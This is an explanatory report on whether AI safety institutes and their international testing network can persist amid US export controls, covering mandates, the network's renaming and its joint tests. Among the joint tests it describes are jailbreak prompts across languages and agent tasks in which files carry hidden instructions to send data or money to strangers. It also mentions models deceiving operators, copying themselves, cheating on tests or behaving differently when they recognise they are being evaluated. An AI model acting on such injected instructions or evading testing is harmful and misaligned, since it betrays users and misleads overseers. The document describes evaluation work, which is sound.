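# Whether multilateral AI safety institutions can persist when national policy emphasises export controls

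## Safety institutes, export controls and what it means for an institution to persist

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States, Japan, Canada, Singapore, the European Union and several other governments followed. Many have worked together in an international network since 2024. The institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and most of the companies that build them are American.

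In 2026 the US government began to use export controls, along with informal requests to companies, to decide who may use or test the strongest AI models. An export control requires a government licence to transfer goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. British and Japanese testers are foreigners under American law, so a policy aimed at adversaries can also shut out partners. The damage depends on what the institutes need from American companies and from one another.

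### What a safety institute does

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI) around the time it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper, states that the institute's mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Its three jobs were testing advanced models, doing basic safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, researchers and the public.

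The testers ask whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or obtain a weapon, how easily an attacker can break its safeguards, and what harm it might do through manipulation or bias. They also look for abilities that could let a model escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself. Wählisch (2026) explains in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* that testers often loosen a model's safeguards and give it software tools and internet access to see the worst it can do. They therefore often need more access from the developer than an ordinary customer account provides.

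Ministers had several reasons for doing this work inside government. In 2023 the companies that made the strongest models did most of the testing themselves, with no common standard, and nobody outside could verify the results. National security tests require classified knowledge that only governments hold. A government will also struggle to regulate technology it does not understand.

The new institute had little power to go with these tasks. It was not a regulator, it would not certify any model as safe, and it took no responsibility for decisions to release one. Its access to models rested on a pledge. Leading companies had promised priority access to its predecessor, the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government said it would seek the same for the institute. Wählisch points out that testers who find a serious danger cannot make the company fix it or delay a release, and may lose its cooperation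 if they criticise it too forcefully. Their limited influence comes largely from pre-release testing, in which an outside body examines a model early enough for the developer to repair a flaw before the public can exploit it.

Governments also wanted testing in more than one country. A model built in California soon has users in Seoul and Berlin. The UK government promised to share its results with other countries where companies would deploy the models, if it could do so safely. At a second summit, in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In a press release that day, the UK government described the aim as a common understanding of AI safety, with aligned research, standards and testing. Without such alignment, two institutes might test the same model by different methods and get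 results that no one could compare. Foreign testers also have the advantage of not answering to the developer's home government. For a country with no frontier developer, testing is also one of the few ways to get first-hand evidence about systems its citizens already use.

### What export controls can cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls that matter for AI. A licence is permission from BIS for a transaction that the rules otherwise forbid. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, its destination, its use and its user, according to BIS's guidance for industry (2024).

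If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to France, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and naturalised citizens are exempt, as BIS's *Deemed exports* page explains. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a named item. The law professor Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative and criminal penalties as for any other breach.

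With AI, a government can control the chips that models run on, the model's weights, or the use of a model over the internet.

The law is clearest on chips, which are physical goods. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, reports that a rule of November 2026 added restrictions on data centres abroad that rent out computing power. The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to five countries where American officials see a high risk of diversion, including Singapore, which has a safety institute and took part in the Seoul agreement. Chip controls mostly don't affect safety testing, though, because an institute can test a model on the developer's own machines.

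Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Rozenshtein considers them the cleanest fit for export law because they are the technology itself. Yet the United States has hardly tried to control them. The Biden administration put certain weights on the control list in January 2025, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule was not formally removed until November 2026. Even if enforced, a control on weights would miss most users, because they use models online while the weights stay on the company's servers.

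The law is much less settled on access over the internet, where a user sends a prompt and the developer's servers send back an answer. BIS has held since 2009 that its rules do not cover cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS on a bill that would change this. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to the trade-law note *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), but it was still not law in mid-November. While the bill was pending, in June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It lifted the order within three weeks.

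Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic probably did not "export" anything by answering a foreigner's question. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and a person who receives an answer never sees the weights, the design or the source code. The department would probably reply by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, access begins to look like a slow form of export. But BIS itself has said that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

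These doubts offer a foreign institute only limited reassurance, because it relies on companies that give access voluntarily, and a company may comply with a doubtful order or even a request that has no legal force. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models in June 2026, reportedly at the US government's request, according to *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House.

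### How controls can reach a cooperative body

Export controls affect safety institutes most directly through access to models. An institute cannot test the newest model without access to it, and pre-release testing is likely to end first because it depends most on special arrangements with the developer. Chatham House lists foreign safety institutes among those that lose out when Washington restricts foreign access.

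The rules on foreign staff attract less notice. A control on model weights would bar a developer's employees from accessing them unless they were US citizens or permanent residents, and Rozenshtein warns that those barred may include the researchers needed to fix the flaws that worry the government. Exchanges between institutes face the same problem. In an early progress report, Britain's AI Safety Institute described an agreement to work closely with its American counterpart and another with Canada that opened routes for staff secondments. If a British researcher went to work at the American institute, showing that person controlled technology would be a deemed export to Britain. The rules also cover "deemed re-exports", which occur abroad. An institute in London, for example, might need a licence before sharing controlled American technology with a visiting colleague from India.

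Safety institutes also exchange findings, and a finding about a dangerous model can itself be dangerous. American export rules define "technology" broadly, as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of what a model writes, such as material that would enable a cyberattack. If so, a test report that reproduced such material could need a licence before it went to a partner abroad, though this requirement is an inference from the wording of the rules. In practice, a milder effect seems more likely, with cautious lawyers, less detailed reports and slower exchange.

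Safety institutions could gain or lose money and political attention. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel for the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how governments have come to treat frontier AI as a security matter and argues that the June cut-off strengthened the push in Europe for home-grown models. A ministry that pays for a national model may have less money for joint tests. But alarm can also lead governments to spend more. Germany's National Security Council decided that same month to create an AI security institute, and Wählisch notes that the issue had gained attention there through a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

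Trust is the hardest of these channels to measure. Joint work takes planning, and partners will plan less of it with a country that may withdraw access overnight. Chatham House argues that such restrictions weaken the shared evidence and habits of cooperation that governments would need in a cross-border crisis. That is plausible, but Chatham House was writing within weeks of the events, and only the institutes' later conduct can confirm it.

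### The case for controls

A serious counterargument is that controls can keep the strongest models on a few companies' servers, where the companies can still repair or withdraw them. Testing is most useful when someone can act on the result. Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download (an open-weight model), nobody can recall the copies, and any danger that testers find later remains in them.

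Export controls may also give the countries that keep their access a reason to test together. If Washington must decide which foreigners to trust, a group of public institutes with vetted staff, secure computers and common methods is an obvious candidate. Chatham House reports attempts at the 2026 G7 summit to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced systems. Hurel, who is critical of American policy, accepts in the RUSI commentary that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access. Vetted experts could receive more advanced versions of a model, with and without safeguards, in a controlled environment. An institute could do far better tests that way than through a public account.

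All of this assumes that the foreign institutes are admitted to the trusted group. Hurel's complaint is mainly about who sets the tiers, whether anyone publishes the criteria, and what recourse there is for those excluded. Chatham House adds that restrictions will not fully prevent the technology from spreading, and that holding a model back just before its release does not slow development at the frontier. Excluded countries may turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese, which no trusted group controls. Even a successful group of trusted testers would be narrower than the cooperation based on openness and transparency that governments envisaged at Seoul.

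### Existence, activity and function

*Institutional design for a post-liberal order* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2020) cites a count of 561 international organisations created since 1815, of which 218, or 39 per cent, have ceased to exist. Many of the survivors do little. In *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, Julia Gray (2018) classified international economic organisations since 1950 and found about 52 per cent alive and functioning, about 10 per cent essentially dead, and nearly 38 per cent "zombies", which still exist but are not truly active.

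An institution can persist at three levels. It persists in existence if it has not closed or been absorbed into another body, in activity if it still meets and publishes, and in function if it still does the job it was founded for.

Suppose five countries around a lake set up a commission to test factory waste before it reaches the water. The country with most of the factories then closes them to foreign inspectors. The commission still exists, since it keeps its office and treaty, and it is still active, since its chemists meet twice a year and publish papers on sampling methods. But the chemists now sample the open lake, after the waste has entered it. The commission has lost most of its function, though someone visiting its meetings might not notice.

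A stagnant organisation that keeps meeting still has some value because, as Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, it can preserve legal authority, memory and channels of coordination, and can adapt when politics change. A change in what an organisation produces may also be a healthy adaptation. Gray's framework compares an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past, and the lake commission might do quite well on that measure. Safety institutes need a more specific test of function, which is whether they still examine the strongest models, with enough access and early enough for the results to matter.

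### Funding, shared testing and mandates

Funding, shared testing and a mandate might keep a safety body going when the government that matters most to it restricts access. A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a statute, executive order or agreement gives the body.

The best general evidence concerns resources. Debre and Dijkstra followed a sample of 150 international organisations between 1815 and 2014, and found that the size of the secretariat was the only factor that significantly explained which ones died. Organisations with large staffs coped better with outside pressure. Flexibility clauses, which negotiators write into treaties to absorb shocks, made no difference, and they think their results raise questions about the durability of informal networks. They acknowledge that powerful states invest in the organisations they value, so a large staff may partly be a sign of support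 that would have kept the organisation alive anyway. At the national level, the UK government put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce and promised to continue its 2024–25 funding every year to the end of the decade, provided the institute could show a continuing need. Such funding pays for staff and computers, but it does not oblige a developer to hand over a model.

Shared testing might also help cooperation persist, because institutes that have built common methods would lose something by working separately. They can keep practising on open-weight models, which they can download without asking the developer. It is less clear whether this practice will preserve the skill or the standing to test models they cannot download.

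A mandate can give an institute a right to access that it would otherwise have to request as a favour. The British institute began without such a right, whereas the European Union's AI Office has statutory powers to request information about general-purpose models and to evaluate them. But a government can also change a mandate. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave national security and American competitiveness more weight in its mission. Wählisch concludes from this that a new German institute needs stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, but expects even these to give it only "some protection" against the next change of government.

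## The international network of institutes and its change of name

The safety institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. They launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and have since given it a new name, a new leader and a narrower purpose. They made these changes while the US government was turning against the phrase "AI safety", and may have narrowed the Network's purpose to keep the United States, its most important member.

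### From Seoul to San Francisco

In the Seoul statement of May 2024, published by the UK government, leaders declared a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners". They also listed steps that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring harms and safety incidents, and exchanging or jointly building tests. Neither the ambition nor the steps were binding. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, announced the launch of the Network at the summit, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology's notice of the first meeting (2024). That agency is part of the Commerce Department and houses the American institute.

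Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but did not join the network, and Kenya joined without having signed. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), an analysis from a Washington think tank, treats Germany and Italy as potential members until September 2024, when the American government confirmed that Kenya would fill the last place for the time being.

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the first meeting in San Francisco that November, and the American institute became the Network's first chair. The Network's stated mission was to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Its members chose four areas of work: pursuing safety research, developing best practice for testing models, finding common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and promoting global inclusion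 and information sharing (NIST fact sheet, 2024).

The network's members also agreed that risk assessments should be actionable, transparent, comprehensive, iterative, reproducible and open to many stakeholders. A joint research agenda covered synthetic content (AI-generated text, images or sound), which people can use for fraud or abuse. Three of the institutes had already led a first joint test.

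In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, outside researchers Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) urged the Network's members to seek consensus on safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. The guidance the Network has published so far covers testing but not these frameworks.

### How the Network is run

The Seoul statement is the Network's founding document, and the San Francisco mission statement builds on it. The announcements from Seoul, San Francisco and San Diego mention no treaty, permanent secretariat or common budget. At the launch, NIST listed governance, structure and the frequency of meetings as details the members still had to discuss.

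Members pay for their own work. Around the San Francisco meeting, governments and charities made separate pledges totalling more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. For example, the American aid agency USAID set aside $3.8 million, South Korea promised $1.8 million a year for four years, and the Knight Foundation committed $3 million. Since then, members have met alongside large AI conferences, which many of their experts would probably attend anyway.

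Britain has coordinated the Network since December 2025. The British government describes the job as helping to shape the members' work on measurement, which suggests little formal power. UK AISI has described Britain as holding the role "in 2026", and the members have not announced who, if anyone, will take over.

Debre and Dijkstra find that large secretariats help international organisations survive, an advantage the Network appears to lack because it seems to have no staff of its own. But a government that has lost interest can easily remain a member, since it doesn't have to pay a subscription or send anyone to a headquarters. The continued membership of all ten is therefore weak evidence that they value the Network, and their joint work is a better guide.

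### The San Diego meeting

The members had planned to continue their work at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Donald Trump was president by then, and the American institute took no part in the summit, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). Vice President JD Vance told the leaders in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* reports that a month later NIST instructed partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the skills it expected of them. In June the Commerce Department removed "safety" from the name of its own institute.

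The United States still sent a representative to Vancouver in July 2025, when the directors met under the Network's old name. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists every member except Kenya as present. American involvement in the practical work was less visible. The members published the results of their third joint test for the meeting, and UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* names every member except the United States as a participant.

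In early December 2025 CAISI, the renamed American institute, hosted the network's members in San Diego. By the end of the meeting, the network had a new name and Britain was its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported the change in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, based on a draft document. The UK government confirmed it a day later in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British officials called it a "re-focus" that would help the science of measurement keep pace with the technology. They did not say what had happened to the American chairmanship.

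CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, a summary by a digital-governance project, describes the San Diego meeting as changing the network's mandate as well as its name. The British announcement did not include a new mission statement, so judging the extent of the change requires comparing what the members committed to in 2024 with what they have announced and published since San Diego.

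| Subject | Aims in 2024 | Aims and work since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall purpose | Advance the science of AI safety | Strengthen the science of AI measurement and evaluation |
| Research | AI safety research, with a joint agenda on synthetic content | Research on how to evaluate models and systems |
| Testing | Best practice for testing and evaluating models | Kept, and now the main work |
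| Test results | Common approaches to interpreting them | Advice on reporting them; the first guidance leaves interpretation out |
| Risk assessment | A shared scientific basis | Members undecided on whether tests should start from a theory of harm |
| Information | Possible sharing of information on models' capabilities, limitations and risks | Members undecided on what evaluators should disclose |
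| Incidents | Possible monitoring of harms and safety incidents | No mention |
| Inclusion | Global inclusion, with attention to cultures and languages | Kept in part: tests should consider different languages and cultures |

The Network's testing practice survived best. Its members have said least about the aims that would require them to tell one another about particular dangers. The Seoul statement offered information sharing and incident monitoring only as possibilities, so this loss is smaller than it looks. Enthusiasm for innovation predates 2025, since NIST's 2024 fact sheet presented the Network as a way to avoid a patchwork of rules that could hamper innovation.

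### The Network's work since the change

In February 2026 the members published what they had agreed in San Diego. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of consensus, most of which any careful tester would accept. The members agreed, for instance, that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, and state how uncertain the results are.

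One of the five open questions is whether evaluators should use "risk models", theories of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. The participants left this open because some tests, such as public benchmarks of general ability, are not designed to measure risk. Another question is how much evaluators can disclose about their methods without helping someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

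The United States endorsed the statement and took some credit for it. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI had founded the Network and that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts. Both NIST and UK AISI expected further talks at the India AI Impact Summit that month. UK AISI did not mention them when it next reported on the Network, so it is unclear whether they took place or whether Americans attended.

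That next report, UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), covers a July 2026 meeting in Seoul between the members, companies and civil society groups. The members demonstrated testing tools and discussed the difficulty of evaluating AI agents, which are systems that use other software to carry out tasks by themselves. UK AISI listed the United States as a member but did not say which members attended. It also did not mention the June order, then only weeks old, that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models.

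The Network's first best-practice guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), came out at the same time as the Seoul meeting. The members wrote it for third-party evaluators, who test models for governments and businesses. It covers tests that software marks automatically, often using another language model as the judge.

According to the part on objectives, evaluators should define exactly what they want to measure and then choose an existing test that measures it. A test is little help in comparing the leading models once they all score near the top. Scores can also mislead if the questions were in a model's training data.

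Evaluators should score every model's answers by the same rules so that the results are comparable. They do not always need to give every model the same prompt, because a prompt that works badly with one model reveals little about what that model can do.

The third part covers capability elicitation, which means adjusting prompts and settings until a model shows the abilities the evaluator wants to measure. If the evaluator adjusts them on the same questions used for the final score, that score will be too high. The members therefore recommend splitting the questions into three separate sets. With 100 questions, an evaluator might use 5 to become familiar with the model's behaviour, 70 to improve the prompts, and the remaining 25, kept unseen until then, for the reported result.

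The last part covers running the test and finding errors. Evaluators should keep full logs and read transcripts, because a model may cheat by looking up the answers online. They should also report any sign that a model has recognised it is being tested, since it may behave differently in ordinary use.

The members rely on NIST AI 800-2, an American document on automated evaluations, throughout the Network's guidance. They adopt three design principles from it (comparability, realistic conditions and cost control) and refer readers to it for detail on almost every stage. The guidance links to a draft of the document. In March 2026, NIST (2026) told its advisory committee that public comments on the draft would close at the end of that month. The members also recommend British and Singaporean testing software and, for log analysis, cite a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI.

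This gives the United States considerable influence over the common method, even if its officials miss some meetings. It also ties the method to AI 800-2, a document the US government can rewrite. NIST's presentation listed its tasks under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which included removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Nobody has proposed similar changes to AI 800-2, and the other members could keep using the old text if NIST made them.

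The guidance leaves out much of what governments founded the institutes to do. It excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and "propensity" tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also excludes studies of whether a model makes people better at a task, which testers would use to find out if the model helps someone build a weapon. The members explain that new evaluators will probably begin with automated tests, and that later publications may cover the rest. They intend to look at agents next.

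Several institutes have meanwhile written papers on the questions left open in February. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for more work on the applications that people use. The French institute wrote about priorities for evaluators with little money or time. The Canadian paper, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, names the European Union's AI Office as another author in the series and lists none from the United States. It suggests that evaluators who find a way round a model's safeguards could send the details securely to trusted parties, such as the Network's members. This is close to the sharing of risk information that governments imagined at Seoul, although it is only a proposal.

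### A lost purpose or a retained member

One critical reading is that the Network gave up its purpose. Its members used to describe their subject as the risks of AI and how to reduce them. They now describe it as measurement, which they justify mainly on the grounds that businesses and the public must trust AI before they will adopt it. An article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, describes the same shift in other forums of liberal democracies in 2025, including the G7, and attributes it chiefly to the Trump administration's influence. The article does not discuss the Network, but the Network's change fits the same pattern.

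A more favourable reading is that the other members gave up the word "safety" and some ambitions to keep the United States in the network. NIST's explanation of why CAISI takes part lends this some support. NIST says the aims are to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises that CAISI will continue to advocate for American interests. An official could defend a network for measurement science in those terms much more easily than a network of safety institutes. The German Marshall Fund counts continued membership among the safety policies that the Trump administration has kept, and advises Europeans who want to work with Washington to speak of catastrophic risk or cybersecurity and avoid the label "AI safety".

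There is no public evidence that the United States threatened to leave or made the new name a condition of staying. Americans attended the Vancouver meeting under the old name. Britain had also replaced "safety" with "security" in its own institute's name, so other members may have needed little persuading. The change probably made membership easier to defend in Washington, but nobody outside the talks can tell whether it was needed to keep the United States in.

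The other members received American methods and a common vocabulary in return, which help with the original aim of making the institutes' results comparable. There is no visible American contribution to the third joint test or to the 2026 papers. The Network clearly still exists and is active, and its function has survived in part. The promised work on agents will be a good test of whether the rest has survived, because dangerous capabilities are much harder to avoid in that work than in a guide to marking multiple-choice questions.

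### Germany and other possible members

Germany may be the next to join. It formally decided on 8 June to found an institute. In August, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) still considered the institute's scope, legal form and location open in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, and discussed the case for a limited company on grounds of pay and flexibility. By the end of that month, the institute had begun work in Berlin without any ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

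The federal cybersecurity office and the Federal Network Agency, a regulator, form the core of Germany's AI safety institute, according to heise online's *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut kommt nach Berlin* (2026). Its mandate remains unsettled. Wählisch reports that the digital industry association Bitkom wants it to focus on threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty, while researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want its remit to include privacy, employment and healthcare. Bitkom's narrower remit would make the institute more like the British one.

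The German institute is supposed to work with international partners towards common standards, and the Network is the obvious place to do so. Germany signed the Seoul statement, and France already belongs to the Network alongside the European Union, so being an EU member state should not keep Germany out. The members have not announced an invitation to Germany. Having an institute does not guarantee membership, since Wählisch counts India among the countries with one and India is still outside the Network.

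## Joint tests run by several institutes

The Network's members have tested AI models together three times, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. Smaller groups have also run tests, and the United States and Britain twice examined a company's model before its release. The Network has mostly used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so export controls can do little to stop its exercises. The controls can be a much greater obstacle to joint tests of the strongest models, which companies keep on their own servers.

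### How a joint test works

The language exercise of February 2025 is a good example. Nine members took part, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) later published the details in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The members wanted to know whether a model's safeguards hold in languages other than English. They worked in six steps:

1. They chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2. With two models they could compare patterns that a single model might not reveal.
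2. They took about 700 English prompts from three public collections. Many asked for help with crimes, privacy breaches or piracy, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (a "jailbreak").
3. They divided nine other languages among themselves. Canada took Cantonese and Farsi, for example, and Kenya took Kiswahili. Native speakers checked the translations, which came to more than 6,000 prompts.
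4. Singapore's institute, which led the work with Japan's, fixed the settings. These included the maximum length of an answer and the "temperature", which controls how random a model's choice of words is.
5. Singapore ran the prompts in all ten languages with its own testing software, Moonshot. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on a slightly different computing set-up, to see whether that changed the results.
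6. A third model judged whether each response was acceptable, and then staff at the institutes judged the responses themselves. The human verdict counted where the two disagreed. The institutes discussed the borderline cases and added a "not applicable" category for responses that fitted nowhere else.

Human evaluators judged one model's responses acceptable 85.1 per cent of the time on average across the languages, and the other's 73.7 per cent. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English. The models did worst against jailbreaks. Japan's institute found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese but 26.3 per cent in English, a difference that a company testing only in English would have missed.

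The exercise also showed that an institute relying on an automatic judge can overstate how many responses are acceptable. For one set of 400 Japanese responses, the judging model accepted 359 (about 90 per cent), while the Japanese staff accepted 319 (about 80 per cent). The model missed about half of the 81 responses that the staff rejected. Across the exercise, the most common cause of disagreement was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

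The human scores also had flaws. Annotators could see the automatic verdict before giving their own, which Japan's team thought might bias them, and Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another. Some prompts also meant different things in different countries. A request involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so the Canadian annotators considered the prompt invalid.

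Britain led a separate part of the exercise, on cybersecurity. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the British institute gave Mistral Large 40 hacking tasks in English and Korean, with ten attempts at each, and ran a French test of 13,000 prompts ten times. American staff helped analyse the results. The published findings concern method and include no cybersecurity scores.

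### How a small difference in method changes a score

The pilot exercise of November 2024 was much simpler, which makes it easier to see where a difference in results came from. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on the same public set of primary-school maths problems. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step before answering. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports first scores of 96.4 per cent for the United States, 94.8 for Britain and 89.9 for Singapore.

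The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how many tokens (pieces of words) the model was allowed to write and how the software picked the final answer out of the text.

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 18. The model works through several lines of arithmetic and ends with "18 eggs". If the length limit cuts the response off before the last line, the software finds no answer and marks the problem wrong. It may also mark it wrong if it expects a bare number and finds the word "eggs" as well. In both cases the model can do the sum but gets no credit for it.

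After the teams corrected such problems, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, although the model had not changed. Britain's score remained 1.6 points below the American one, a gap larger than the margins of error the two teams reported. The British team may have used different worked examples, since the report mentions only the American and Singaporean teams as sharing a set.

The institutes also tested reading comprehension, including questions that the text did not answer. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. No team had made a mistake this time, but the American team had asked the model to reason before answering and had spent longer improving its prompts, while the others had kept theirs basic.

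Both approaches are valid, but they measure different things. Basic instructions are closer to what a casual user would type, whereas a tester worried about misuse needs the higher figure, because a determined attacker will also work carefully on the prompt. If governments had agreed to act on any model that scored above 80, the American institute would have flagged the model and the other two would not have. This is the best argument for joint testing on harmless material, since it is much better to discover such a disagreement on school arithmetic than on a dangerous new model a week before its release.

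### Tests of AI agents

The July 2025 exercise dealt with agents, which are harder to test because they take actions as well as write answers. Every member except the United States took part. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) published the full results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

Singapore led a part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were plainly malicious. Others were ordinary, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send someone's data or money to a stranger. An agent passed if it refused a malicious task or completed an ordinary one without doing harm. The testers used simulated tools, so no real money or data could move.

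A larger closed model passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average, and a smaller open-weight model passed 23 per cent. These rates are well below those in the language exercise, although the models and tasks were different and some agents failed only because they could not use the tools. This time the institutes used two judging models and did not show their verdicts to the human annotators. The better judging model's verdicts still differed from the humans' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language.

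Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which its institute, Australia's and the EU AI Office ran two open models on hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. (The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the Office's role.) Most of the settings mattered surprisingly little. Neither rewording the instructions nor removing one of the agent's tools had a significant effect. Doubling the number of tokens an agent could use barely helped, even for a model that kept reaching the limit. Higher temperatures reduced the success of one model but not the other. Making more than five attempts at each task made the results hardly more certain, so institutes could save money by stopping at five. These findings are useful because partners can see which differences between their tests they can safely ignore.

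Singapore and Korea took up the subject again in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve office tasks in which an agent might reveal too much even though nobody attacks it. In one, the agent must send meeting notes to everyone who attended, including people from an outside firm, without telling that firm that its client is thinking of suing it. The two institutes agreed on the tasks, scoring criteria and judging model, and then each built its own version of the test.

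On the six tasks that Singapore designed, one model did everything correctly and safely in 58.3 per cent of runs of Singapore's version and 35.0 per cent of runs of Korea's. Almost all of the gap came from mistakes in the work itself, since the model handled the data safely in every run in Singapore and in all but one in Korea. The two institutes would therefore agree that the model was careful on these tasks but disagree about how competent it was. They had deliberately kept the differences between their versions to see whether these affected the findings. In Korea's version, for instance, the agent had to call a tool to ask the user a question, while in Singapore's it took turns with a simulated user. Because the versions differed in several such ways at once, nobody can say which difference lowered the score.

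### Who runs the tests

An institute can take part in a joint test without being able to run one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined each member's documented role in the three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any of the three. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but the lead institute ran them, and Kenya's staff scored the results using a framework designed elsewhere.

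The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role or could have filled one. Canada's position suggests that national wealth does not fully explain the division of roles. The Network's testing depends heavily on Singapore and Britain, and if either lost interest, the other members would keep the papers but might struggle to repeat the work. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise.

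The judging models in the agent exercise were also least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were among those best placed to notice this, but they had little control over the models.

### Open and closed models

The tests differed in how the institutes reached the models.

| Test | Institutes that ran the models | Models | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, late 2024 | United States, Britain | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet; OpenAI's o1 | Closed |
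| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Open |
| Languages, February 2025 | Singapore, with repeats by Japan and Australia | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Open |
| Cybersecurity, February 2025 | Britain | Mistral Large | Open |
| Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea | Two unnamed models in the main test | One open, one closed |
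| Cybersecurity, July 2025 | Britain, EU, Australia | Two unnamed models | Open |
| Data leaks, June 2026 | Singapore, Korea | Three unnamed models | One open, two closed |

American export rules exempt software that is already widely available, as Harvard Law Review explains. Once Meta has published a model's weights, an engineer in Nairobi can download and test them without a licence. The engineer can also keep a copy, so a later change of policy in Washington will not stop the test. An institute can also run the model on its own computers, so that nobody can alter it halfway through. France's institute did this for its variation in the agent exercise.

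Institutes can lose access to closed models. In their 2026 test, Singapore and Korea used all three models over the internet, as ordinary customers do. This works well for models already on sale, but a company can close an account, and in June 2026 the US government showed it was willing to order a company to cut off foreigners.

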